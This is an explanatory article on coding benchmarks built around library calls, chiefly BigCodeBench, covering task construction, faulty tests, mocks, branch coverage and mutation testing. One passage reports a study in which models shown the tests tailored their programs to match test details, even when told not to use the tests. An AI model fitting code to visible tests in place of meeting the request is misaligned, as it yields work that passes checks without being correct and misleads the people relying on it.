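# Coding benchmarks with many library calls: what they test in language models and what they miss

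## Why coding benchmarks began to test library use

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that measures how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes programs. The model receives a description of each task and returns code, which a computer runs to see whether it works. The best-known early benchmarks, from 2021, consisted of small exercises that required little more than the Python language itself. Most working programs, however, rely on code that other people have already written, and much of the programmer's job is to find the right pieces and connect them properly. From 2022 on, researchers built benchmarks for this skill too. The main example is BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 packages of ready-made code.

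### A program that reads a table and plots it

Suppose a shop keeps its sales in a file, one row per sale, and wants a bar chart of the total for each month. In Python the program can be this short:

```python
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

def plot_monthly_sales(path):
    table = pd.read_csv(path)
    totals = table.groupby("month")["sales"].sum()
    fig, ax = plt.subplots()
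    ax.bar(totals.index, totals.values)
    return ax
```

The first two lines import pandas, which handles tables, and Matplotlib, which draws charts. Both are libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that a program can import. A line that runs a function from a library is a library call. For example, the line with `pd.read_csv(path)` opens the file, works out where each column begins and ends, and returns a table.

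To write that line, a programmer has to know part of the library's API, the set of functions, parameters and return values that programs use. The pandas API specifies the name `read_csv` (not `load_csv`), the arguments the function accepts, and the type of its result, a table called a DataFrame. The type matters because the next line calls `groupby`, which works on a DataFrame but would fail on the file's plain text. To draw the chart, the programmer also has to know that `ax.bar` needs a position and a height for every bar.

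A unit test is a small program that checks another program on an input with a known answer:

```python
def test_bar_heights():
    ax = plot_monthly_sales("three_rows.csv")
    assert [bar.get_height() for bar in ax.patches] == [30, 5]
```

Here the file holds sales of 10 and 20 in the first month and a sale of 5 in the second, so the bars should be 30 and 5 high. If they are not, the `assert` line raises an error. A benchmark task usually has several such tests, called its test suite, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. The task also has a reference solution, which the benchmark authors wrote and take as correct. They run it against the tests to make sure that at least one program passes. A model's program can differ from the reference solution, for example by adding up the sales in a loop, and still pass.

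### HumanEval and MBPP

Researchers used to grade generated code mostly by how closely its text matched a reference solution, rather than by running tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared the similarity scores of correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks and found that the scores overlapped heavily. A program could therefore look much like the reference solution and still give wrong answers.

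Their alternative was HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The team, most of them at OpenAI, wrote every task by hand because the public code used to train their model already contained solutions to many published problems. Each task gives the first line of a function and a short description, and the model writes the rest. One task is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, which takes a single line of Python. Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, solved 28.8 percent of the tasks with one attempt each, while GPT-3, a general language model without special training on code, solved none.

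A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 tasks. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote the description, reference solution and three tests for each task, and were instructed to keep each function self-contained. When the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 tasks, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved processing lists (a task could have more than one label). Google's largest model solved 59.6 percent of the test problems when given 80 attempts at each.

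According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, frontier models score 95 percent or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, and the remaining errors come mostly from flaws in the datasets. Researchers later released versions with extra tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) treats even these as "legacy anchors", useful only for comparison with earlier work.

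A near-perfect score on these tasks also shows very little about a model's ability to program with libraries. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, counted the libraries used in each benchmark. They found none in 155 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and none in 794 of the 974 MBPP tasks. The others use modules that come with Python, such as `math` or `re`, which searches text for patterns. None of the tasks needs pandas or NumPy, the standard library for arrays of numbers. On GitHub, the main public store of program code, they found about 21 million Python files that import NumPy and almost 6 million that import pandas.

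### Tasks from Stack Overflow

The first benchmarks to fill this gap took their material from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) built *DS-1000*, a data science benchmark, from popular questions about seven libraries: NumPy, pandas, SciPy, Scikit-learn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Matplotlib. They kept 451 questions after filtering, then rewrote many of them to bring the total to 1,000 problems.

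The rewriting was a defence against memorization. A model trained on text from the web may have seen a popular question together with its answer. To measure this effect, the researchers tested Codex on 20 exercises from a NumPy collection that exists in thousands of copies on GitHub, and Codex got 72.5 percent right. They then changed the task in each exercise without making it harder, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum, and accuracy fell to 23.6 percent. In 36 percent of cases the model still produced the answer to the original exercise. Memorization is a serious concern for library tasks because the best-documented calls also have the most copied examples.

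Libraries complicate grading in other ways. Lai and colleagues had to use a fixed version of each one, because a call that works in a newer version of TensorFlow may fail in an older one. Checking only the output also can't distinguish a slow loop from a single fast NumPy operation that returns the same numbers, even when the question was how to avoid the loop. For about a fifth of the problems, the researchers therefore required or banned certain functions or keywords in the code. The best model they tested, a version of Codex, solved 43.3 percent of DS-1000.

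Wang and colleagues aimed for breadth with ODEX, a benchmark of 945 tasks that covers 79 libraries and has descriptions in English, Spanish, Japanese or Russian. Some library calls are hard to test. Programs cannot safely send requests to websites during grading, so the annotators replaced the network with a mock, an object that returns a prepared reply. When a program produces random numbers, the test can only check that they fall in the right range.

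Just over half of the ODEX tasks use a library. On the English tasks, the strongest Codex model solved 57.8 percent of those without libraries and 37.5 percent of those with them. It solved only 9 percent of the Matplotlib tasks across all four languages. Wang and colleagues did not match the two groups for difficulty, so libraries may not account for the whole gap. But the gap in English was wider for the strongest Codex model (20 percentage points) than for the weakest (16 points), which suggests that library knowledge had not improved as fast as general coding ability. These results explain why researchers wanted library benchmarks, but they are for models from 2022 and don't show how current models perform.

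Neither benchmark does much to test whether a model can combine several calls. The average reference solution in DS-1000 is 3.6 lines long, and *DSCodeBench* criticizes such solutions as easy, one-off snippets that are unlike real data-science code. ODEX solutions are even shorter, at 1.9 lines by the count in *ARBench*. Tasks this short mostly test knowledge of one or two functions. The sales chart above requires more, because the code has to pass a result from pandas to Matplotlib in a form that Matplotlib accepts.

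### BigCodeBench and the two abilities

BigCodeBench's human annotators expanded examples from ODEX into full tasks with the help of GPT-4, according to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024). The reference solutions average 10 lines, by Liu and colleagues' count. Each task is still a single function, whereas tasks in repository-level benchmarks require changes to an existing project with many files.

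| Benchmark | Tasks | Libraries | Tests per task (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | none in 155 tasks | 7.7 |
| MBPP | 974 | none in 794 tasks | 3 |
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 7 | 1.6 |
| ODEX | 945 | 79 | 1.8 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 139 | 5.6 |

The tasks involve 723 different function calls and fall into seven domains, according to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025). *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that 63 percent of tasks use at least one library for computation, 44 percent for general utilities, 31 percent for visualization, 30 percent for system operations, 10 percent for time, 8 percent for networking and 5 percent for cryptography. These shares add up to far more than 100 percent because most tasks mix domains or libraries. The average task uses 2.8 libraries, according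 to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026). The 139 libraries include modules that come with Python, such as `os` for files and folders and `json` for a common data format, so the benchmark covers fewer outside packages than the total suggests.

Models that solved almost every task in the older benchmarks did much worse on tasks that test library use. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested the same six models on several benchmarks. Claude Sonnet-4, an Anthropic model, failed 2 of 164 HumanEval tasks and 11 of 378 MBPP tasks, but 109 of the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, the harder subset of BigCodeBench. This gap overstates how hard library use itself is. The tasks in the subset were chosen partly because earlier models had failed them, and Sharifloo and colleagues attribute some of the failures to unclear descriptions and overly strict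 tests.

*Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of code models, describes BigCodeBench as a challenge to invoke many functions "as tools" and says the tasks demand "precise comprehension of complex instructions". The central claim about benchmarks of this type is that a model that composes library calls in code shows both that it can use tools and that it can follow complex instructions. "Tool" here means a function used inside the program, whereas an AI agent's tool call is a structured request that outside software carries out.

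An example from Huynh and Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation*, helps to distinguish tool use from instruction following. A user asks ChatGPT to remove the rows without a product number from a sales table, fill missing prices with the median price, fill each missing quantity with the last known one, and save the result under a given file name. Tool use here means knowing that pandas has functions called `dropna`, `median` and `fillna`, what arguments they take and what they return. Instruction following means applying the right treatment to the right column, leaving nothing out, and using the file name that the user gave. A program might contain only valid calls but fill missing prices with the last known price instead of the median, or it might reflect all four requests but crash because it calls a function that pandas does not have.

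Evidence from the older benchmarks also suggests that a model's ability to follow long instructions and its ability to use libraries can fail separately. Chen and colleagues found that Codex had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations in standalone functions that used almost no libraries. In ODEX, Codex did worse when a task needed a library, even though the benchmark's English descriptions average only about 14 words.

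BigCodeBench marks each task pass or fail, so a single result covers both the model's use of libraries and its understanding of the request. A pass is evidence of both, at least for the requirements the tests check. A failure is harder to interpret because someone has to read the program and the error message to find out whether the model misused a library or misunderstood the request.

Liu and colleagues object that benchmarks that let models use libraries freely cannot distinguish a model that understands an algorithm from one that has memorized the call for it. One of their tasks requires the model to fit a straight line to data using only NumPy. A program that calls scikit-learn's `LinearRegression` gets the right line but breaks the instruction. In a task without that restriction, the same call is good programming, but a pass is no evidence that the model could have written the regression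 itself.

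## How a many-library task is built and graded

Every BigCodeBench task contains a description of a Python function, the import lines for its libraries, the first line of the function, a reference solution and a test suite. The model receives the first three and writes the rest of the function. It normally doesn't see the reference solution or the tests used to grade its code.

### One task from prompt to verdict

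*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis on predicting when generated code is wrong, includes the full prompt of one short task. The task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and forms all its permutations, or possible orderings. The function must shuffle each permutation, add up the absolute differences between neighbouring numbers, and return the average of these sums. For the order 1, 3, 2, the differences are 2 and 1, so the sum is 3.

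The prompt ends with two import lines and the first line of the function, and the model has to start its program with them. A correct answer could be:

```python
import itertools
from random import shuffle

def task_func(numbers=list(range(1, 3))):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for order in itertools.permutations(numbers):
        order = list(order)
        shuffle(order)
        total += sum(abs(a - b) for a, b in zip(order, order[1:]))
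        count += 1
    return total / count
```

Even here, the program has to convert one library's output before the other can use it. `itertools.permutations` returns each permutation as a tuple, a sequence that a program cannot change, while `shuffle` works by changing a list. The program crashes unless it first turns each tuple into a list. It would also crash if the model wrote `order = shuffle(order)`, because `shuffle` rearranges the list but returns nothing.

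The function already goes through every order once, so the average would be exact without the shuffle, which only adds random error. Someone seems to have added the shuffle so that the task would need a second library. The prompt also describes the default list as the numbers from 1 to 10, but `range(1, 3)` in the first line contains only 1 and 2. Two numbers have 2 permutations and ten have 3,628,800, so a model that changes that line to match the description could produce a program too slow for the grader's time limit.

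Researchers grade an answer by running it in an isolated environment, a separate installation of Python with its own copies of the libraries, so that libraries installed for one task don't interfere with another. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), a study of the library versions that models ask for, built a new environment for every run and stopped any task after 180 seconds. If a model did not specify a version, the study installed the newest release as of February 2026. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead used a fixed Python 3.10 environment for each task when producing a corrected edition of BigCodeBench. Fixed versions, as in DS-1000, make results easier to compare.

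The tests then call the function and examine what it returns. One test for the permutation task could be:

```python
def test_three_numbers():
    result = task_func([1, 2, 3])
    assert isinstance(result, float)
    assert 2 <= result <= 3
```

The two `assert` lines form the oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the observed result is right. The shuffle makes the result vary from run to run, so the oracle accepts any decimal number (a `float`) between 2 and 3. It uses that range because the differences between neighboring numbers add up to 2 or 3 in any order of 1, 2 and 3. This check is lenient enough that a program that omits the shuffle and returns about 2.67 every time still passes.

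A stricter test could set the seed, the starting value from which Python computes its random numbers. The reference solution would then return the same result on every run, and the test could check for exactly that result. But such a test might reject a correct program that shuffles differently, for example with `random.sample`, because the program could use the same random numbers in another way and get a different average.

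A program has to pass every test, so one that passes five out of six gets the same result as one that crashes on its first line. Huynh and Lin describe an alternative by Yeo and colleagues that squares the share of tests passed, so five out of six would earn 0.69. In one of Yeo's examples, five programs each failed at least one test and scored zero on the usual measure, but averaged 61 percent with partial credit. All-or-nothing grading makes sense for a function that someone wants to use, since a sales report with one wrong column is still wrong. However, it also means that a single faulty test can fail a correct program.

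In one study, models solved tasks much less often when they couldn't see the tests. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five small and mid-sized models the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks with and without the tests. Without them, the models solved between 15.5 and 24.4 percent of tasks at the first attempt. With all the tests in the prompt, they solved between 37.2 and 54.7 percent, and telling them not to use the tests made little difference. The researchers inspected the programs and found that the models had most often adjusted details to match the tests, such as the exact wording of an error message in task 15. Some of the failures when the tests are hidden therefore come from details that a model could not know from the prompt, rather than from weak programming. The gain doesn't show how many, because visible tests also help a model correct its mistakes.

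### Complete and Instruct prompts

BigCodeBench has two versions of every prompt. The Complete version is a docstring, the text Python programmers use to document a function. It gives the parameters and their types, the return value, the errors to raise, and examples of the function in use. The Instruct version condenses this into a request closer to what a user might type into a chatbot.

For the permutation task, the two versions are nearly the same. The Complete version adds a list of required library functions and one example, which shows only that the result for 1, 2 and 3 is a `float`. In other tasks, the docstring contains details that matter more. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* reports that when BigCodeBench's creators tested models in 2024, the best solved about 60 percent of tasks with Complete prompts and 50 percent with Instruct prompts.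 The average drop across models was 8.5 percent, which the creators attributed to the missing detail. That explanation is plausible because both versions use the same tests, so a test can check what the function does with an empty file even if the shorter prompt leaves that out.

In the thesis, Thomas Klassert combined the Instruct request with the requirements and examples from the Complete version, and four open-weight models produced more correct programs in every domain. But Klassert also reworded the instructions around the task, so the added details may not account for all of the improvement. A BigCodeBench score means little unless the researchers report which version they used.

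The prompt tells the model which libraries to import, even in the shorter Instruct version. The Instruct prompt in the appendix of Klassert's thesis contains both import lines, and *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* also lists import requirements as part of each task. Klassert writes in the main text that neither version gives additional context about the necessary libraries, but this is right only in the sense that the prompt contains no documentation for them.

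BigCodeBench therefore tests how well a model uses given libraries more than how well it chooses among them. The import line determines how much choice remains. `from random import shuffle` names the function, while `import itertools` leaves the model to find `permutations` among about twenty functions. After `import pandas as pd`, the model still has to choose from hundreds. But unlike a programmer who starts from an empty file, it doesn't have to decide whether pandas is the right library or whether a simple loop would do.

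### What a solution requires

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) also gives the average of 2.8 libraries per task. That average includes modules supplied with Python. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* counts 813 tasks that import at least one third-party library. The other 327 tasks, more than a quarter of the total, need only Python's own modules, and the permutation task is one of them.

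The benchmark's total of 723 function calls needs similar caution because it may include names that are not strictly functions. Klassert's list of typical calls includes `matplotlib.pyplot`, which is a module, and `socket.gaierror`, which is a type of error, alongside the functions `pandas.read_csv` and `shutil.move`.

The most basic ability is recalling what a function's parameters do. For example, many tasks in the system domain create folders. Python's `os.makedirs` does this, but by default it raises an error if the folder already exists. Unless the model passes `exist_ok=True`, the program may work once and crash the second time.

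The program also has to pass results from one library to another in a form that the second accepts. A program that collects data from a web page might use `requests` to fetch the page and `bs4` (Beautiful Soup) to find the headings in it. `requests.get` returns a response object that contains the page, a status code and other information, while Beautiful Soup needs only the text of the page. If the model leaves out the step that extracts the text, the program can fail even though both calls are otherwise correct.

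Many tasks specify how the program should handle errors, and a program can violate that specification even when its library calls are valid. In task 985, the function has to read a dictionary from JSON data and raise an exception if the dictionary is missing. One program that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined used `data.get("Countries", {})`, which returns an empty dictionary when the key is missing, so the program didn't raise the exception and failed. The model wrote this program when it saw all of the tests, and it seems to have copied the empty dictionary from one of them. It had written a correct program when it saw only some of the tests.

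The result must also have the right type, which is easy to overlook because values of different types can look the same when printed. The sum of a pandas column of whole numbers may print as 30 but have the type `numpy.int64`, so it fails a test that requires Python's own `int`. In a plotting task, a function that displays the right chart but returns nothing fails if the tests require it to return the chart object.

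Tasks in all seven domains require these abilities, but to different degrees. A cryptography task may depend mainly on one exact argument, such as the padding type, while a task that reads files, summarizes them and draws a chart has more steps where one library's output can be the wrong input for the next.

### How GPT-4 and human experts wrote the tasks

Huynh and Lin report that twenty experts worked with GPT-4 to expand the short ODEX examples into tasks. The experts refined the tasks by running test cases in a sandbox, a closed environment for untrusted code. Other language models then attempted the tasks, which seven experts also cross-checked. Human performance on the finished tasks averaged 97 percent.

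GPT-4 can quickly suggest ways to extend a one-line example with a second or third library, and people can reject suggestions that make no sense. Running the code catches mistakes that both might miss, such as a reference solution that crashes, but it only confirms that the reference solution passes the tests. Programmers can solve a ten-line task in many ways, and someone has to write and run other correct programs to find out whether they pass too. Judging by the 97 percent average, most of what competent people wrote did pass, but individual tasks may still be faulty.

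The creators then selected 148 tasks for BigCodeBench-Hard. According to Xue and colleagues, each task had to require more than two libraries, have a longer reference solution than average, and be solved less than half the time by the models tested at the time. Ben Sghaier and colleagues count 854 tests in this subset, nearly six per task, and report that its reference solutions are about 20 lines long, twice the average in the full benchmark.

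The last condition tends to select faulty tasks along with difficult ones, because a faulty test also lowers a task's solve rate. Some tasks in the subset are not difficult. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe simulating dice rolls (task 897) and listing all subsets of a set (task 928) as simple, and models wrote nearly identical correct programs for them whether or not they saw the tests. By contrast, none of the five models managed to build the web server in task 1040.

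### Testing plots and files

Many BigCodeBench functions draw charts or rename files, which is harder to check than a number. For charts, tests usually inspect the chart object, where they can check the title, the axis labels and the height of each bar, as in the sales example. A test that compared the chart with a stored image would reject a correct chart in a different font.

This works well as long as the test checks for properties that every correct chart has. Task 664 asks for a plot of monthly sales, and one of its tests selects only the horizontal-axis tick marks whose values are stored as integers, but Matplotlib normally stores them as decimals (3.0 rather than 3). Elasky and colleagues found that the test rejects every valid program on macOS with Matplotlib 3.8 or later, and their corrected test rounds the values first. The chart looks the same either way, and there was no reason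 to expect that the type of a tick value would matter.

To check a function that works with files, a test typically creates a temporary folder with a few small files, runs the function, and checks the folder's contents. These tests can also contain mistakes. In Task 939, which involves cleaning up file names, one test supplies three files whose names are all reduced to `txt`. The test expects a list with `txt` three times, although a folder can't hold three files with the same name. It therefore rejects a sensible program that adds something to each name to keep the files apart. Elasky and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a check that the function returns three different names, each containing `txt` and made only of letters and digits.

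Even the way a test refers to a file can decide whether a solution passes. In task 1137, the function has to accept a web address or a local file. Without seeing the tests, all five models in Ben Sghaier's study assumed that a local file would be given as an ordinary path, such as a folder name followed by a file name. The tests use a file URL, which begins with `file:`. Both forms are legitimate, but the prompt doesn't mention file URLs.

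### Mocks and web addresses

Functions that use the internet are the hardest to test reliably because a website may be slow, change its content or disappear. Tests can avoid this problem by replacing the network with a mock, as in ODEX. Professional programmers also use mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) shows an example from MLflow, a widely used machine-learning project, in which a test temporarily replaces the project's evaluation function with a mock.

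A mock imitates only what its author thought of, and this can make a test reject a correct program. Suppose a function downloads a price list:

```python
def fetch_prices(address):
    response = requests.get(address)
    if response.status_code != 200:
        raise RuntimeError("download failed")
    return response.json()
```

Websites send a status code with every reply, and 200 means that the request succeeded. The function checks the code before it reads the prices, which is good practice. Now consider this test:

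```python
@patch("requests.get")
def test_prices(fake_get):
    fake_get.return_value.json.return_value = {"tea": 3}
    assert fetch_prices("any address") == {"tea": 3}
```

During the test, `patch` replaces `requests.get` with a `MagicMock`, an object from Python's standard testing tools. The test specifies the prices in the reply but not the status code. When a program reads an attribute that hasn't been specified, the `MagicMock` creates another mock object for it. `response.status_code` is therefore a mock rather than the number 200. The function treats this as a failed download and raises an error, so the test fails.

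Without the status check, the same function would pass, although it would be worse in practice. Other ways to check the reply give different results:

| How the program checks the reply | Result with the incomplete mock |
|---|---|
| It does not check | Passes |
| `if response.status_code != 200:` | Fails, because a mock is not equal to 200 |
| `if response.status_code >= 400:` | Fails, because Python cannot order a mock and a number |
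| `if not response.ok:` | Passes, because a mock counts as true |
| `response.raise_for_status()` | Passes, because the mock accepts the call and does nothing |

All four checks are reasonable, and a model can't tell from the prompt which of them the test will accept. Elasky and colleagues note that BigCodeBench users reported this flaw in tasks 211 and 215, where the tests build `MagicMock` replies but never set the status code. The reference solutions presumably don't compare the status code with a number, or they would have failed too and the creators would have noticed. Setting the status code in the mock is a small repair. The instructions for building mocks in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), for example, call for a stand-in for `requests.get` that returns a status code of 200 and a dictionary as its JSON content.

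Even when the prepared reply is complete, the program must request it through the function that the test replaces. The test above replaces only `requests.get`. A program that opens a session with `requests.Session()` and calls the session's own `get` method bypasses the mock and contacts the real internet. It will then fail if the environment has no connection or the real site returns something other than the prepared reply.

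The import lines in the prompt reduce this risk. If a program began with `from requests import get`, it would keep a direct reference to the original function, and a later `patch("requests.get")` would not affect it. Because every model starts from the same imports, test writers know which name to replace, but they can't know which of the library's functions a model will choose.

A test that uses a real website accepts all these routes, but it depends on the website. One of the tests for task 1005 uses an address that now returns error 502, a server error, so a program that needs the page can no longer pass. A newer model can therefore fail with the same code that would have let an older model pass while the address still worked.

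Programmers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same version of the code. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) lists failed connections to remote computers and unset random seeds among the causes. In their documentation, the maintainers of BigCodeBench acknowledge flaky tests, network queries that time out and missing random seeds. A dead address, like the one in task 1005, instead makes the test fail every time.

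Reading the test does not always reveal such faults. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that test code often lacks the information needed to decide whether a test is flaky, and that the decision must also consider the environment in which the test runs. The test code for task 1005, for example, did not change when the address stopped working.

Rerunning the reference solution before each evaluation helps. If the solution needs the dead address, it will fail too, and researchers can exclude the task or replace the address with a mock. Rerunning does not help with tasks 211 and 215, since a reference solution that never compares the status code passes every time. When Elasky and colleagues used language models to review the whole benchmark, the review also missed the flaw in task 211, though it found the other nine of the ten bugs that users had already reported.

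## What branch coverage says about the tests

A faulty test can reject a correct program, but a test suite can also let a wrong one pass. Branch coverage is the usual evidence that BigCodeBench's tests avoid this second error. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that the tests reach about 99 percent branch coverage and conclude that the benchmark can assess generated code comprehensively. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites the same number as evidence that the tests reliably show whether a repaired program is correct. Branch coverage is worth reporting, but it can't support either conclusion by itself, because it measures which parts of a program the tests run, not whether they would fail if the program contained a mistake.

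### Statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score

The simplest measure is statement coverage, also called line coverage:

$$\text{statement coverage} = \frac{\text{statements that the tests execute at least once}}{\text{all executable statements}}$$

This can miss half of a decision. Suppose a program contains the line `if price < 0: price = 0`. A test with a negative price executes both the check and the correction, so statement coverage is complete even though no test has tried a normal price. Branch coverage counts the two outcomes of the decision separately:

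$$\text{branch coverage} = \frac{\text{decision outcomes that the tests execute at least once}}{\text{all decision outcomes}}$$

The test with the negative price covers only 50 percent of the branches. A loop also counts as a decision, because the program either repeats it or moves on.

Neither formula includes the oracle, so a test with no `assert` line can reach full coverage. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to rebuild whole programs, gives the example of a test that only checks whether the program ends without an error. To measure this weakness, *ProgramBench* ran a trivially wrong program against its tests. The program passed 18.5 percent of the tests that a model had generated without quality checks and 3.7 percent of those it had generated with them.

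Mutation testing takes the oracle into account. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that the tests detect}}{\text{all mutants that behave differently from the original}}$$

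The denominator of the mutation score leaves out equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program (*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, 2025). For example, in a program that finds the largest number in a list, changing `if x > best` to `if x >= best` doesn't change the answer, so no test could detect it. No method can identify every equivalent mutant, so the score depends partly on how researchers treat the mutants that survive. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) counts a surviving mutant only if a language model can write, within eight attempts, a test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

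*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) notes that some test suites reach 100 percent coverage but have a mutation score of only 4 percent.

### A wrong join with full coverage

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples wants the total sales of every product, including products that nobody has bought. One table lists the products and another lists the sales. To combine them, a program needs a join, which matches the rows of two tables by a column they share. A left join keeps every row of the first table, while an inner join keeps only rows that have a match in both. The reference solution uses a left join:

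```python
def sales_per_product(products, sales):
    if sales.empty:
        raise ValueError
    table = products.merge(sales, on="product", how="left")
    return table.groupby("product")["amount"].sum()
```

A product without sales gets a blank amount, which pandas counts as zero when it adds up the column. The task has two tests:

```python
def test_totals():
    products = pd.DataFrame({"product": ["tea", "coffee"]})
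    sales = pd.DataFrame({"product": ["tea", "tea", "coffee"],
                          "amount": [10, 20, 5]})
    result = sales_per_product(products, sales)
    assert result["tea"] == 30
    assert result["coffee"] == 5

def test_empty_table():
    products = pd.DataFrame({"product": ["tea"]})
    sales = pd.DataFrame({"product": [], "amount": []})
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        sales_per_product(products, sales)
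```

The function body has four statements and one decision. The first test executes three of the statements and one outcome of the decision, so it reaches 75 percent statement coverage and 50 percent branch coverage. The second test executes the rest, which brings both measures to 100 percent.

Suppose a model writes the same function but leaves out `how="left"`. Pandas then defaults to an inner join, which drops products without sales. Both products in the first test have sales, so the wrong program passes. A third test that included cocoa in the products but not in the sales would detect the mistake, because the reference solution returns 0 for cocoa and the wrong program has no entry for it. But this test executes no new statement or branch of the reference solution, so someone who used coverage to decide when to stop adding tests would have stopped before writing it.

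The 99 percent for BigCodeBench, like the 100 percent in this example, is the share of decision outcomes in the reference solutions that the tests execute. It is the same whichever model is evaluated. A submitted program can contain decisions that the reference solution lacks, such as a special rule for duplicate products, and the tests may never reach them. The figure also does not mean that the tests catch 99 percent of wrong programs. To estimate that share, researchers would have to collect wrong programs and run the tests on them.

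### Logic inside library calls

In the join example, code inside pandas' `merge` determines whether cocoa is kept or dropped. Testers normally measure coverage of the program under test, not the libraries it imports, so everything `merge` does counts as a single executed line. The `plot_monthly_sales` function from the first example contains no branches, so any test that runs it to the end reaches full coverage, even if the test doesn't check the chart.

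Libraries contain a lot of this hidden logic. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* applied a standard set of small changes only to functions that recent contributions to each project had modified, plus some closely related ones. Even so, this produced 20,006 mutants in pandas and 21,240 in SciPy.

Sharifloo and colleagues measured how much the reference solutions of several benchmarks rely on function calls and how much they rely on decisions. One of the benchmarks was LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of programming contest problems. Cyclomatic complexity, the second measure in the table, is usually one plus the number of decisions in a program.

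| Benchmark | Function calls (average) | Cyclomatic complexity (average) | Length (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| MBPP | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.0 | 9.0 | 29.5 |

The solutions in BigCodeBench-Hard make almost as many calls as those in LiveCodeBench but have about half the complexity. They make roughly three calls per decision, compared with fewer than two in LiveCodeBench. The count of 11.9 calls includes Python's built-in functions, so not all of them are library calls. Even so, branch coverage misses more of what these programs do than it does in LiveCodeBench.

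The figures also suggest that high branch coverage is fairly easy to reach on these tasks. A complexity of 4.7 means between three and four decisions, or about seven outcomes, and each task in the subset has almost six tests. *CodeT*, a 2022 study of model-written tests, also found high coverage on HumanEval. For all but one of the models, the tests covered more than 94 percent of both the statements and the branches in the reference solutions. The study attributes this partly to the number of tests and partly to how short the solutions are, with an average of 6.3 statements and 4.4 branches.

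Decisions in the code also seem to explain little of why library tasks are difficult. On LiveCodeBench, Sharifloo and colleagues found that models failed more often when the reference solution was more complex, and a single complexity measure explained up to 32 percent of the variation in failure rates. On BigCodeBench-Hard, they found no statistically significant link. This would make sense if the difficulty comes from what the calls do, but the number of calls did not predict failures there either, and unclear instructions may have hidden any pattern.

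Mutation testing can miss the same kind of gap if its mutants come from a standard list, which usually replaces arithmetic operators, comparisons, logical connectors, constants and return values. The reference solution for the join contains no arithmetic, comparisons or connectors. A tool could change one of its strings, but pandas raises an error if a column name doesn't exist or the join type isn't valid. The first test would detect all such mutants, so the suite could get a perfect mutation score without testing cocoa. To reveal the gap, the tool would need a rule that changes `how` to `"inner"`, another valid value.

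*Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) changes the instruction rather than the code, altering the stated intent of a task and producing a program that fits the altered version. Changing "every product" to "every product with a sale" could produce exactly the wrong program above. The paper also found that short functions offer little material for mutation. Only 29 of the HumanEval problems yielded at least five detectable mutants with every method compared, the minimum the study required.

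### Triggering a fault and detecting it

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tested high-coverage suites against wrong programs written by models. Five models, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, attempted the tasks in HumanEval+, MBPP, BigCodeBench and NaturalCodeBench, a benchmark designed to resemble real coding work. Each model wrote ten programs from the original prompt and ten from a version with deliberate defects, such as missing or ambiguous requirements.

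This produced 233,300 programs. To find the faulty ones, the researchers had a language model write additional tests meant to make each program behave differently from the reference solution. They counted a program as faulty if its output differed on at least one test, which gave them 73,785 faulty programs. Many were easy to expose, with about 16 percent failing more than 99 percent of the tests. The researchers discarded every fault that more than a quarter of the tests exposed, then kept only the remaining fault that was hardest to expose for each task and model. The final set has 6,066 faults, of which 3,925 come from BigCodeBench.

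Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* that trivial bugs inflate the scores of test suites, since almost any test catches them. That is a good reason to remove easy faults, but the results then describe only about 8 percent of the faulty programs, deliberately the hardest ones.

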